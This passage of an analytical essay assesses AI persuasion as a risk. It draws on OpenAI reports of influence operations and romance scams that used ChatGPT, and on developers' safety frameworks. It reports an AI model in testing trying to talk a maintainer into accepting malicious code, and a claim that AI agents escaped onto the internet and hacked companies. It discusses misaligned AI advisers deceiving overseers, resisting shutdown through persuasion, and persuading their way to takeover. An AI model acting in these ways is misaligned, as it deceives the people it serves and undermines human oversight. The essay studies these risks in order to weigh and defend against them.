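The same operations mostly failed on social media. One of them defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, and most of its comments were replies to its own articles. Modest successes can also fade. OpenAI put one Russian operation in Category 3 in 2024, but by August 2025 the operation's main X account had only 172 followers.

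The Rybar case comes closest to isolating the effect of audience size. An operator generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most viewed post got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. The same model wrote all the posts at the same time, so OpenAI reasonably concludes that the number of followers mattered more than the text.

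### Operations that fooled editors and employees

The Russian operation in Category 5 had the most visible consequences. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operatives appeared to control the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The operators had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

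Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators of one influence operation claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in May 2026 in the name of the regional education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles associate with wartime massacres. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

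AI probably contributed little to this success. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and anyone with decent Spanish could have forged the email. OpenAI also found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their account of their impact is unreliable. The case does show that a covert operation can still cause an international stir.

It does show how easily people can help an employer whose aims they don't know. The operators recruited staff in Latin America who apparently did honest research for the center and wrote much of what it published. Nobody had to persuade them to support the Russian cause. A misaligned AI that needed human helpers could use the same method if it could pay them and maintain a false identity.

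Fluent writing mattered more in an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time. Its operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles into about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to improve their English and to write pitches to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The operators had to convince only a few editors to reach a large audience. One outlet, a community section of the website Daily Kos, didn't require an editor's approval at all, because staff don't review posts there before publication.

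But front organisations don't always work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed accounts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts in Israel. According to Fortune (2026), posts from individual accounts got few views, although some of the Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

Refusals by one company's model may not stop a determined state. In October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user described a much larger effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own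 computers.

Yet the campaign against Takaichi seems to have reached almost nobody. The YouTube videos OpenAI found had single-digit views, and the campaign's most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user said that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so some of its posts had probably disappeared before OpenAI looked.

### Fraud, where rare successes are enough

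Fraud can be profitable even if it persuades very few people, whereas an influence operation needs to persuade many. If a scammer contacts 100,000 people and one in 1,000 sends $500, the scammer makes $50,000. A survey experiment with a few thousand participants could easily miss an effect on one person in 1,000.

In February 2026, OpenAI described a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It worked in stages:

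1. The scammers paid for social media adverts for a fake dating agency, aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining.
2. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to the messaging service Telegram.
3. There, human workers and automated accounts gained his trust. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write messages pressing him to complete "tasks" that required larger and larger payments.
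4. The scammers invented a final fee, which they called the "kill", and blocked him once he had paid all he could.

ChatGPT also produced daily reports that estimated how much money the scammers could take from each target at the end of the scam. The scammers' messages suggested they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify these figures.

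Even if the figures are right, they don't show how much AI added. Romance scams are much older than chatbots, and this one still needed a human staff. OpenAI thinks the targeted adverts were a key reason people responded. But the scam resembled the laboratory experiments more closely than the propaganda did, because it drew people into long conversations and adapted to what they said.

Another group, also very likely in Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It posed as law firms that could recover the money and demanded fees in advance. It most often used ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes asking for American English or the style of a lawyer. AI may have helped this group mainly by letting it reach victims whose language its members couldn't otherwise write convincingly.

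These losses matter for the larger risk because the same approach could work on somebody who has a password or access to a laboratory. A fraudster has an easier task, though, because he can target anybody with savings, while an attacker who needs a particular laboratory's materials has to persuade one of the few people who can reach them.

### False applicants and extremist recruits

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes a deceptive employment scheme involving IT workers, similar to cases that AISI collected. A person who gets a job under a false identity may receive a computer, a password and a salary. They have to persuade only the people who do the hiring, who expect applicants to sell themselves and may never meet them in person.

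Intelligence services can also pose as the employer. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes accounts, probably in China, that drafted emails in the name of a consulting firm to American state officials and policy analysts. The emails flattered the recipients, offered well-paid advisory work, and tried to move them quickly to a video call. One account asked how to install software that swaps faces in live video. OpenAI couldn't establish whether the emails were sent, and found no evidence that anybody replied.

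AISI gives examples of extremists using AI to recruit but no number of recruits, and it warns that such examples don't show how effective AI is at influencing people. The evidence for recruitment is weaker than for fraud because it mostly shows attempts.

### Grok and the "white genocide" claims

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok made unprompted claims about South Africa that resembled those of Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions Grok receives before it replies, but didn't name the person responsible. It promised to publish those instructions and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

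If xAI's explanation is correct, a single employee could change what a chatbot told people worldwide without retraining the model or hacking anything. Users noticed quickly because the claims were out of place. They would probably have taken longer to notice a slanted answer to a question about South Africa. Published instructions help outsiders check for such changes, but they don't reveal a bias that a company has trained into the model.

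Nobody measured whether Grok's claims changed any minds, and the eight-week study of hidden persuasion suggests that even a subtler attempt would have had little effect on public opinion. The episode is better evidence that a company can lose control of the political views its chatbot expresses than that a chatbot can control what its users believe about politics.

In a case that AISI reported from its own testing, a model tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, though no human had asked it to do so.

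### How much the absence proves

The strength of Tadepalli's argument depends on how likely powerful AI persuasion would be to leave visible traces. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is already a powerful persuader in the real world. If such persuasion would leave traces 80% of the time, and nobody finds any, that probability falls to about 17%. If it would leave traces only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 41%.

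An influence operation can hide who is behind it, but if it changed millions of minds, the change would appear in polls and votes. Persuading one engineer or minister would leave no such trace, so a lack of evidence is a much weaker sign that such persuasion hasn't happened.

Investigators can also miss operations that succeed on a moderate scale. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reports Nimmo's statement that OpenAI could connect the Chinese articles in Latin America to a set of posts on X only because it had seen how the operators used its models. OpenAI cannot see how operators use models that they run on their own computers. The Iranian articles appeared for 15 months before OpenAI exposed them. In 2024, Bond quoted Nimmo's warning that operations which fail for years "can suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them".

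Slow adoption might also explain part of the absence. The experiments in which AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers ended only in May 2026, which left campaigns little time to act on the results before the midterms. Organisations often take years to change how they work. But software engineers adopted AI quickly once it became useful to them, so delay isn't inevitable.

There is better evidence that many operators are unskilled. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* finds that some AI-enabled operations rely on mass-produced, provocative content that gets very little engagement. The people running these operations may have little reason to do better. In the campaign for the alleged cult leader, written instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day and asked for daily progress updates, which rewards frequent posting even if nobody reads the posts.

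Tadepalli treats foreign propaganda as a test of what the most motivated and unscrupulous users can achieve, but the operations in OpenAI's reports mostly produced articles and short comments. AI has performed best in long, factual conversations with people who wanted to talk, which these operations didn't hold. The romance scammers did hold long conversations and, by their own account, made money. The Reddit experiment, in which AI replied to people who had asked for counterarguments, also produced strong results.

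The operators' lack of skill protects the public for now, but that may not last. AI can increasingly plan and run campaigns in addition to writing their content, so an incompetent propaganda office could come to depend less on its own staff. A misaligned AI acting for itself would not need to impress a superior with the number of its posts. Both would still have difficulty finding an audience.

### Between the average person and the average professional

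Linch estimates that AI outside the laboratory is more persuasive than the median human but less persuasive than the median professional. The estimate covers social engineering and building political or religious movements, as well as conversations about policy.

The laboratory results are the main reason to put AI near the top of this range or above it. They may understate what the models can do, because researchers face practical and ethical limits on how they let a model persuade people. But Linch considers the experiments contrived and doubts that gifts of less than £1 reveal much about larger donations.

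Linch gives more weight to two observations from outside the laboratory. First, AI persuasion seems to have had little effect there, apart from some notable exceptions. Second, according to Linch's later essay, people in jobs that depend heavily on persuasion have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office work. If AI did much of their work as well as a professional, they should have adopted it as eagerly as software engineers have.

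The second observation is useful because it doesn't depend on detecting covert activity. Companies have a strong incentive to use a tool that increases sales, and they can do so openly. But a salesperson also relies on a company's reputation, a list of likely customers and the authority to agree a discount. A company might be slow to give these to an AI even if it were more persuasive than a human. Adoption therefore depends on how much companies trust AI and how well it fits their work, as well as on how persuasive it is.

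Linch is only moderately confident in the estimate and thinks most researchers who run persuasion experiments would rate AI higher. Linch also thinks people understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or cybersecurity.

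## How developers, governments and experts rank the risk

Developers' safety frameworks suggest that they find it hard to write rules for AI persuasion, as we would expect if Linch is right that people understand it poorly. A safety framework lists the dangers a company checks its models for and the precautions it will take if a model becomes capable of causing them. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all name manipulation in at least one current framework, but they disagree about whether to test for it before release and how persuasive is too persuasive.

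### OpenAI removed persuasion and later listed manipulation

In its first Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, OpenAI graded four dangers from low to critical: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach the critical level for persuasion if it could get almost anyone to act against their own natural interest, which no experiment has come close to showing.

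Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, which are now biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Persuasion also isn't one of the framework's "research categories", which are areas that OpenAI doesn't yet track but that might become severe. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its published rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

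Persuasion fits some of these criteria badly. Propaganda isn't new, and changes of opinion mostly fade, though the decisions people make in the meantime can be irreversible. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

In May 2026, OpenAI listed manipulation as a risk again, in a second document explaining how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said there that its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which does not list persuasion, remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

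OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. OpenAI also estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be. It sets no tiers and gives no such estimates for manipulation, where it describes its approach as exploratory. It argues that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best addressed by monitoring how people use a model after release.

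Relying on monitoring is reasonable for influence operations, since OpenAI has caught several by watching what their operators asked ChatGPT to do. But a company can monitor only the models it hosts, not those that operators run on their own computers. Monitoring is also poorly suited to catching a misaligned assistant that slants its advice to one minister, because the conversation would look like ordinary work.

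### Google's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A critical capability level is a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result.

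Google would then have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. It also recommends a minimum level of security against theft of the model. The level is the same for models that give dangerous help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, but Google doesn't necessarily consider the three dangers equal, because it gives different reasons for CBRN weapons and manipulation. It reasons that the people who would gain most from stealing a model that helps with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be capable of doing so. Harm from manipulation, in its view, would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself, so very expensive security isn't justified.

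The argument about speed works for public opinion but is much weaker for a request that an official approves within the hour, and the threshold is meant to cover high-stakes contexts.

Google also considers what other companies have released. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's own probably adds little risk. This exception could matter a lot for persuasion, because small open-weight models can be nearly as persuasive as commercial ones. The April 2026 version also introduced lower warning levels for harms that are significant but not severe. These cover CBRN weapons and misalignment, but not manipulation.

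Google treats manipulation as something people do with a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares companies' frameworks, puts it under misuse and lists misalignment separately. For misalignment, Google checks whether a model understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight. A model could be good at persuading its overseers even if it is poor at hiding from them.

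A Google representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests of persuasion with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) presents the study by Akbulut and colleagues as part of the same effort.

### Anthropic's concern with trusted systems

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) mentions highly persuasive AI only in a footnote. Anthropic recognised the potential risks but thought the ability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, still has no threshold for persuasion. Anthropic reserves this policy for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and research on AI's effects on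 society.

One of the policy's thresholds covers much of the concern about persuasive advisers, even though the policy seems to rank the risk low. The threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for deception. Anthropic expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies, where a system could manipulate its successors' training and the evidence about their safety. It recommends that developers make a strong case that their systems won't commit this kind of sabotage. As the risk grows, that case would probably include evidence that the models aren't inclined to deceive or manipulate users.

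Anthropic warns that AI systems that can automate AI research might do much of the analysis behind a safety assessment, so assessors should consider that much of the key evidence could be suspect.

The main danger in these passages is that a system people already trust could mislead them. Anthropic includes this among the worst risks without measuring how persuasive the system is. That agrees with the critic who said the problem of trusted AI advisers hardly depends on persuasive skill. But the demand for a strong case is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It mainly plans to report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk.

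Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which dates from December 2025. Anthropic (2026) says it uses the framework to assess harmful manipulation along with cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control.

### What the European code requires

European law is the most likely reason that manipulation now appears in so many company documents. Independent experts wrote the EU's voluntary code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI models, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led work on its safety and security chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). According to a statement by the chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code gives developers of the most advanced models one way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

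CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the code must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the code's definition of harmful manipulation. The definition covers the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, whether the target is a large population or a "high-stakes decision-maker". OpenAI's definition emphasises influence operations and election interference, and Microsoft's covers manipulation "at scale". The European definition therefore most clearly includes the deception of a single person, such as a minister.

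For manipulation, as for the other three risks, a developer has to do roughly the following:

1. Describe how the model could contribute to large-scale harm.
2. Estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be, using tests of the model and other evidence.
3. Compare the result with risk tiers defined in advance, including at least one that the developer's models haven't reached.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and assess it again, and hold the model back until the risk is acceptable.
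5. Keep watching for problems after release.

The third step has proved difficult. For cyberattacks, METR proposes a tier that a model reaches when it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. For chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches the proposed tier when its guidance makes a non-expert significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR leaves the tier for manipulation blank, with a note that somebody should define one. It suggests safeguards, such as not training a model to secretly influence users' opinions and working with social media platforms that use the model.

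Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) shows how the European code changed company policy. Microsoft's February 2026 update, which followed the code and new laws in New York and California, added manipulation and loss of control, the only two risks required by the code that Microsoft's list had lacked. Microsoft has not set a threshold for either and says it is still researching how to evaluate them.

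Microsoft's screening also seems badly matched to manipulation. Microsoft first checks a model's scores on general skills such as reasoning, mathematics and software engineering for warning signs, then examines the most capable models more closely. But later training can make a model more persuasive, as it apparently did with GPT-4o, without necessarily improving its mathematics. Microsoft plans to move towards screening directly for dangerous abilities as tests improve.

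| Document | Treatment of persuasion or manipulation | Level that triggers precautions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, voluntary framework, April 2025 | Removed | None |
| OpenAI, regulatory framework, May 2026 | One of four listed risks | None yet |
| Google, April 2026 | A form of misuse | One, exploratory |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy, July 2026 | Part of the risk from misaligned systems | None for persuasion itself |
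| Microsoft, February 2026 | One of five tracked abilities | None yet |

The companies that have signed the code are still working on the problem with the European Commission. They discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios at the third meeting of their joint taskforce, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

### The Chinese framework and the international report

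Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a risk framework in July 2025. They listed large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The framework sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines that models must not cross.

In the laboratory's first tests that month, most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none crossed it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. No model crossed any red line. Persuasion therefore looks further advanced than the other two, but the comparison depends on where the laboratory drew each line. Many models would have crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks if it had required only a convincing scam email. The newer tests by Liu and colleagues use the same framework.

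The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on many risks without ranking them. It discusses manipulation under malicious use, alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It concludes that, in experiments, AI can change people's beliefs about as effectively as humans can, and that real-world manipulation with AI exists but isn't widespread, although it may grow. The experts are fairly confident about the laboratory effect but much less confident about real-world effects.

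The report appeared in February 2026, before Hackenburg and colleagues had finished their contests with debaters and canvassers. Its assessment is therefore out of date on the laboratory evidence, but still fits what OpenAI and others have found about actual use.

### Concern is different from catastrophe

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known expert survey to cover manipulation of opinion. It invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. It asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme.

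| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| Manipulation of large-scale public opinion trends | 79% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

On these figures, researchers worried about manipulated opinion slightly more often than about engineered viruses. But a respondent could give both scenarios the same answer for different reasons. Someone who thought manipulation almost certain but moderately harmful, and an engineered pandemic unlikely but devastating, could sensibly answer "substantial concern" to both, even if the pandemic accounted for nearly all the expected deaths by their own estimates.

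Survey respondents also estimated the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent loss of power, and the median was 5% on one version of the question. They weren't asked how much of that risk involved persuasion, so researchers who consider manipulation very concerning could think it contributes almost nothing to the risk of catastrophe, or a great deal.

The low response rate is another problem. If the 85% who didn't reply had all answered, the share with substantial or extreme concern about manipulated opinion could have been anywhere from 12% to 97%, though those extremes are very unlikely. The gap between manipulation and viruses is only six points, so a modest difference between those who replied and those who didn't could reverse it. The researchers also answered before almost all the large experiments on AI persuasion, so the survey can't show how those results would affect their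 views.

### How definitions of severe harm affect the ranking

Institutions disagree partly because they count different harms. In its voluntary framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its document for regulators includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

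Harm from persuasion is usually spread across many incidents. Suppose a romance scam like the one in Cambodia takes $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. It would take nearly 550 such scams to cause $1 billion in losses in one year, and regulators would probably still count them separately. A stolen election might kill nobody and cause no measurable financial damage. OpenAI names election interference as an example of manipulation, but its two numerical tests fit an explosion or a cyberattack much better.

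Anthropic's definition has no such numbers, and a lasting seizure of power would easily fit it. That makes it harder to explain the lack of a persuasion threshold by severity alone. In 2025, at least, Anthropic said it left persuasion out because AI's ability to persuade was poorly understood.

The way institutions sort risks also makes persuasion look less important. If an attacker talks a laboratory worker into handing over a pathogen, most frameworks would count any resulting deaths under biological weapons. If a model persuades its developers not to shut it down, most would count the result under loss of control. The manipulation category is left with only the harm that persuasion does by itself, such as manipulated elections. An institution could rank that category low and still think persuasion contributes to several of the dangers it ranks highest.

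### Why a threshold is hard to set

Suppose a regulator required extra precautions for any model that moves opinions by more than 15 percentage points in a conversation. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 would have exceeded that threshold with plain instructions but not with fact-heavy ones, so the result would depend on how the tester prompted the model. A developer could solve this by trying many prompts, as a determined attacker would, and reporting the highest result.

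The regulator could instead set the threshold by comparing the model's persuasiveness with that of skilled people. Leading models would already cross that threshold in typed conversations, so heavy restrictions at that point would cover many models that have so far had little effect on the public.

Google avoids this problem by requiring both a substantial change in beliefs or behaviour and a reasonable expectation of severe harm. Whether a model meets the threshold therefore also depends on exposure, the target's position and society's defences. This is sensible because those factors largely determine the danger, but it relies much more on Google's judgement than a score would.

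A capability threshold makes most sense where a company would withhold or restrict a model that crossed it. Persuasion is hard to restrict in this way because the same ability helps a model teach or talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. A usage policy lets a company allow those uses and ban influence operations, which is roughly the approach OpenAI prefers. Such a policy works against customers the company can identify and remove, but not against people using a stolen or open-weight model, or against a model that is itself misaligned.

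### What agreement among institutions can prove

American companies, European regulators and a Chinese laboratory all list manipulation as a serious danger. This is decent evidence that the risk is credible enough to examine, but many of their documents share an origin, so the evidence is weaker than if each had been written independently. The four risks in OpenAI's document for regulators match the European code's list exactly, and Microsoft added manipulation after the code appeared. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter and also chaired the international report.

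Inclusion on the list is also weak evidence of how high a risk ranks. The code requires developers to assess all four risks but doesn't rank them. A company may include manipulation because European regulators expect it to, whatever its own staff believe about the probability of a catastrophe. Commercial interests could also lead a company to leave manipulation out, since a strict limit on persuasive ability might make a model worse at sales or customer service.

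For the same reason, OpenAI's removal of persuasion isn't strong evidence that the risk is small. The company moved it to other policies and has published no estimate of its probability or severity. None of the company documents here gives a probability that persuasive AI will cause a catastrophe, so they don't establish whether it ranks above or below biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

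## Arguments for and against giving it priority over other risks

No company has published a probability for catastrophic persuasion, so anyone ranking it has to compare it directly with other dangers. The main case for a high rank comes from a December 2026 essay by Linch, who counts AI persuasion among the most important capabilities to worry about. Linch thinks persuasion plays a key part in many of the earliest and most probable routes to AI takeover. The main other risks that could take priority over it are engineered pathogens, cyberattacks, and loss of control to an AI that needs no human help.

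### Dangers that need fewer steps

One argument against giving persuasive AI priority is that persuasion does harm only if somebody acts on it and the action turns out to be disastrous, while a released pathogen can kill people whatever they believe. Martin (2024), in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, singles out bioweapons and cyberattacks as the most worrying near-term weapons. AI can help with both largely through software, the damage could be very large, and many people could gain the means to cause it.

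In Martin's worst story about bioweapons, a terrorist cell releases a virus that kills more than half the world's population within months. Cyberattacks look less severe. A computer virus that spread through a heavily automated economy might kill millions, but Martin thinks extinction would be very unlikely. Persuasion could plausibly be more severe than cyberattacks, because people can rebuild a power grid but may not be able to remove a dictatorship or a misaligned AI they have put in charge.

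However, AI hacking has a stronger record outside the laboratory. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount that by March 2026 Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state. They also recount that AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in May and were hacking other companies by July. The three writers are campaigners who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, so they have a reason to stress such incidents. But AI persuasion has no comparable record of serious incidents.

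The argument from fewer steps also has a weakness, because the other dangers have steps that involve people too. A terrorist group that wants a bioweapon needs someone able to make it and willing to use it. Martin calls recruiting such people, and keeping them committed to mass killing, one of the most significant barriers for terrorists. If AI persuasion lowers that barrier, part of the risk from pathogens comes from persuasion.

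### Whether a powerful AI would need persuasion

An AI that could persuade a whole society to submit could probably do many other things too. Amodei compares powerful AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks whether it could dominate the world through weapons, cyber operations, influence operations or manufacturing. Influence is only one of these, so blocking it might just lead a misaligned AI to try another.

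How well this objection works depends on how capable the AI is. If each of the four means has a 50% chance of success, independently of the others, the AI has about a 94% chance of succeeding with at least one of them, and about an 88% chance without persuasion. For a weaker AI with a 10% chance on each, the figures are 34% and 27%. Removing persuasion therefore reduces the weaker AI's chance of success by about a fifth, but the stronger one's by only about a fifteenth.

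The objection is therefore much stronger against very powerful systems than against early ones, and Linch's claim is mainly about early routes. The real difference is probably larger than in the example, because a weak AI would also need people to build its weapons and run its factories.

Even a system that could take power in several ways might prefer persuasion. In Kastner's fictional scenario about a superintelligence, the system originally took power in a military coup. Kastner replaced the coup with a gradual political rise through persuasion, reasoning that a system able to control robots well enough to defeat the human military could probably manage something less heavy-handed. Kastner imagined the AI as superhuman at politics, but tentatively thinks it might only need to match the best human politicians and know extremely well what everyone wants.

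This is a good reason to think a takeover would involve persuasion, but a weaker reason to think better defences against persuasion would prevent the takeover, since Kastner's AI could still fall back on the coup.

### Which ability comes first

After writing most of the December essay, Linch read METR's November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and several people's reactions to it. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research, and leans towards seeing a pause on AI as the greater priority, both for the world and for Linch personally. Linch still thinks much of the essay's analysis points in the right direction.

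*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes a similar guess, on evolutionary grounds, that AI will become superhuman at mathematics and programming long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion. But it also expresses doubt, because language models could already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court.

Whether superhuman persuasion arrives before automated research matters because persuasion is most useful to an AI while humans still do most of the work and hold most of the power. If it came years earlier, it would be a separate danger that deserved its own precautions. If automated research comes first, it may quickly produce systems that surpass people at persuasion, hacking and weapons design at around the same time. Precautions against persuasion alone would then have little time to help.

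But even with automated research, people would still have to decide how much computing power the AI systems get and whether to release the next one. Fewer people would make these decisions, each would matter more, and they would depend heavily on the AI's own account of its research. Linch's concession therefore hardly affects the case for worrying about an AI that people trust for advice, though it does weaken the case for worrying about one that is a superhuman orator.

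People who favor a pause in AI development can also take persuasion seriously. A pause would delay superhuman persuasion and most of the competing risks, so anyone who thinks a pause is achievable has good reason to make it the first priority. But the models that already out-persuade experts in typed conversations would remain available, and opponents of a pause would have a reason to use them against it, because it would depend on continued support from politicians and voters.

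### Neglect and possible remedies

Linch complains that many people in AI safety see persuasion as one item among many. This is an impression rather than a count of researchers or money, but it fits the companies' safety frameworks, most of which set firm thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks and none for persuasion. Poor measurement makes the problem worse. Linch thinks it is hard to know how persuasive AI was even three months ago.

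*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that propagandists spend perhaps ten billion dollars a year, and that companies spend hundreds of billions on digital advertising, where they can quickly see what works and adjust. Most of that advertising is harmless, but it gives companies a strong reason to make AI more persuasive, and there is no similar legal market for deadlier pathogens.

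Neglect raises a problem's priority only if more work on it would help. A developer can hold back a model that could design pathogens, or remove the dangerous knowledge from it. But a model that can explain and argue well can also mislead, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that these measures may not be the right response to misinformation, which comes from more general abilities.

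Martin recommends at least not training models specifically to persuade or manipulate, since a persuasion tool could get people to act against their own interests without money or force. That would be easy, but models would keep most of their ability to persuade, because such training added little to commercial models in the *Science* study. Defences on the listener's side, such as independent checks on an AI's advice, look more promising and don't require making the model worse at explaining things.

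### What alignment work already covers

If researchers can build AI that reliably does what its developers and users intend, it won't deceive them for aims of its own. That would remove some of the danger from persuasive AI without separate work on persuasion, which is an argument for funding alignment first.

Alignment work doesn't cover people who use obedient AI for harmful ends, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) points out. nonplus assumes that alignment has succeeded when estimating the chance that a tiny group will control the future. Most of that risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Persuasion could help in either case.

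Successful alignment would prevent the more worrying version of this risk, in which a misaligned AI acts as an adviser inside an AI company or a government. Human misuse would still need separate attention. This weakens the case for a high rank, because the evidence that AI persuasion works is weakest for human misuse. Influence operations have struggled to find an audience, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely moved the users of a chatbot.

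However, alignment may fail without developers knowing. Defences against deceptive advice would then serve as a backup. Some, like the warnings from a second AI that Wachowiak and colleagues tested, can work without making the manipulator honest.

### Slow harm and the chance to correct it

A pandemic can spread around the world before anyone has a vaccine. Persuasive AI would probably take years to damage public judgement, which gives journalists, courts and researchers time to respond. Google gives a similar reason for not requiring very expensive security for manipulative models.

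But people can use that time only if they notice the problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that many AI systems together can undermine a society's shared knowledge, even if no single system does. Convincing impersonations make it harder to verify anything. People may then stop trying to find out what is true and rely on AI that seems expert. Even filters could make things worse by favouring information that looks trustworthy over information that is. A pandemic, by contrast, soon becomes obvious because hospitals fill up.

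Failed persuasion could also do damage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that people who know AI can argue for anything may become more resistant to all arguments, including good ones. They might then ignore an AI that could help them think more clearly, or an accurate warning about a dangerous system. On this view, the small persuasive effects researchers find in ordinary use are only partly reassuring, since they could come from a general refusal to listen.

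False beliefs also have a natural limit, because people who act on them usually run into practical trouble. This limit works well for beliefs about which mushrooms are edible but badly for the belief that an AI is safe, which may cause no trouble until it is too late to correct. The slowness of mass persuasion is therefore a decent argument for ranking it below pathogens, but slowness offers much less protection against the unnoticed bad advice described in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*.

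### How one researcher scored the scenarios

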